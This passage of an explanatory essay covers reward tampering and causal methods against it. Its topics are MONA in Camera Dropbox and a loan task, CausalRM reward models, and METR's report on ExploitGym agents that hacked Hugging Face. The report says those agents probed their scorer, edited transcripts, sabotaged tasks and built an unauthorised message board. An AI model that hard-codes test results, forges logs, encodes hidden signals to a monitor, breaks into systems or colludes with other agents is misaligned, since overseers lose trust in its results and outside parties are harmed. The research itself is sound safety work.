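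The researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that training took into account. With accurate approval, an agent trained on one step at a time pushed in a single box, and agents trained with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons they still performed well without tampering. In all three runs that started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained the agent to stop.

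### What the overseer can still get wrong

MONA doesn't block the path from an action through the overseer's beliefs to the approval for that action, so the agent still has an incentive, as *MONA* acknowledges, to make a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies already works much like MONA, since each rating is applied only to the reply it is about. Such chatbots can still learn to agree with users instead of telling them the truth.

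Hard-coding the expected test results is another exploit that needs only one step. The developer can make it easier to catch by choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands before anyone scores its work. If the developer treats the whole run as one step, MONA doesn't stop the agent from editing the tests early and collecting the reward at the end. But if each command is a step, the overseer has to judge every command without knowing the result.

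It is tempting to improve the overseer's judgement by letting it see what happens next. In the loan environment, the researchers based the approval for a summary on the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The agent then learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. Although the frozen model gained nothing from the agent's success, its decision reopened the path from the summary to the reward:

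A → summary → frozen model's decision → approval

*MONA* therefore ranks methods of producing approval by how much they depend on real outcomes. In the safest method, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and judge whether the action helps. This is also the most restrictive method, because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. The researchers usually prefer that overseers predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Overseers could delegate this prediction to a market, but traders who noticed the coded nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the code without understanding it. The method that depends most on real outcomes is to wait for the actual result, which reproduces ordinary reinforcement learning.

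Nobody has yet tested this ranking thoroughly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test it by replacing the accurate approval with one computed from two simple classifiers. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to tampering. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from results released by the MONA researchers, which Heath checked without repeating the full training. The last row is Heath's best run.

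| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper. With longer training, it might learn either to do the task or to tamper. Heath also ran most settings only once.

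Even with good approval, MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons no overseer can foresee, such as a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that expert players first took for a blunder. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for then-current systems and recommended more monitoring instead. Developers who can see long-term tampering may be able to fix it directly, and if they can't see it, they have little evidence that the loss of performance is worthwhile. The loan experiment supports accepting that loss anyway when even rare concealed failures would be unacceptable, because the monitor there reported almost nothing while the ordinary agent used nationality.

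### Irrelevant features in a reward model

Causal language also appears in research on reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which reply a person would prefer. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a graph in which a prompt and reply contain two kinds of feature. The features $z^c$ should affect the score $r$, but $z^{nc}$, such as length or a flattering style, should not, so they want to block the path $z^{nc}\to r$.

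Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of a reply into two parts and calculates the score only from the first. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training changes the representation to make this predictor fail. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information. In experiments on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models, Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better language models trained with those reward models, and scores that depend less on length and flattery.

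This addresses a different fault from tampering. Suppose a reward model gives a correct solution 5 points, but gives 7 if the same solution is padded to twice its length. Padding exploits a badly chosen reward function, as throwing broken parcels onto the shelf did. A better reward model would give both versions 5 points. But if the agent can overwrite the stored score with 10, it gets 10 whichever reward model the developer uses.

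CausalRM also does not remove an agent's influence on the people who supply the ratings. Its training moves whatever helps predict their choices into the part that determines the score. If a model has learned to write convincing falsehoods and raters prefer them, the features that make the falsehoods convincing predict the raters' choices. Separating those features from the features of a true answer would require information besides the ratings.

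### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR based these findings on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. There was so much material that its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

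To complete a task, an agent had to retrieve a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. Many agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. These agents found a way to work out the flag without breaking in, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called such a scorer "causal". According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented this check.

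The agents therefore believed that they faced a kind of path test, and many looked for ways to defeat it. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 per cent altered some entries, apparently as small trials. If a path test relies on a log, the log becomes part of the reward process, and the designer has to protect the path A → L → R as well.

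But is learning about a scorer an influence *through* it? Let K be what the agent knows about the scorer. An early action A₁ can affect the score by changing K, which changes a later action A₂:

A₁ → K → A₂ → C → R

A₁ → K → A₂ → L → R

Neither path has an arrow into the scorer G. Learning about the scorer leaves G as the default action would have left it, so T(a) for the path through G is zero. By this test, the learning is not tampering. The knowledge affects the score through the agent's own later decisions, and how the designer judges those decisions depends on which path the decisions use.

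Suppose honest work scores 4 without knowledge of the scorer and 5 with it, while a forged log scores 10. If the designer blocks every path through L, the forgery earns nothing. Learning about the scorer is then worth only the 1 point it adds to honest work, and the agent has no reason to learn how to forge the log. This holds only if the designer scores the early action together with what it leads to, because the early action by itself only gathers information.

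This block would miss another use of the knowledge. An agent that learns which features the scorer checks can write code that handles only those features, and the resulting gain goes through C, like the gain from hard-coded answers. The designer could mark K as delicate and score the agent as if it had learned nothing about the scorer, but then the agent would also get no credit for reading published marking criteria. A student may read the criteria for an exam but may not break into an office to find them, even if the information is the same. Similarly, the break-in at Hugging Face was wrong because of how the agents got the information, whatever effect it had on their scores.

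The test also does not detect failed attempts. The agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period METR examined. If an agent tries to forge a log and fails, its score does not change, so T(a) is zero even though the agent intended to raise its score through a blocked path. To catch such attempts, an auditor has to examine the agent's reasoning or test whether its behaviour changes when a passing score is guaranteed.

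Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help other agents cheat. This lowers the agent's own score, so a path-specific objective applied to that score has no illegitimate gain to remove. The designer would have to draw one graph that contains every agent's score and every channel between the agents, including the message board that these agents created without permission. The MONA researchers tried to study coordination in a simpler setting, where two agents bid against each other in auctions. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding but eventually settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA, so the experiment was inconclusive.
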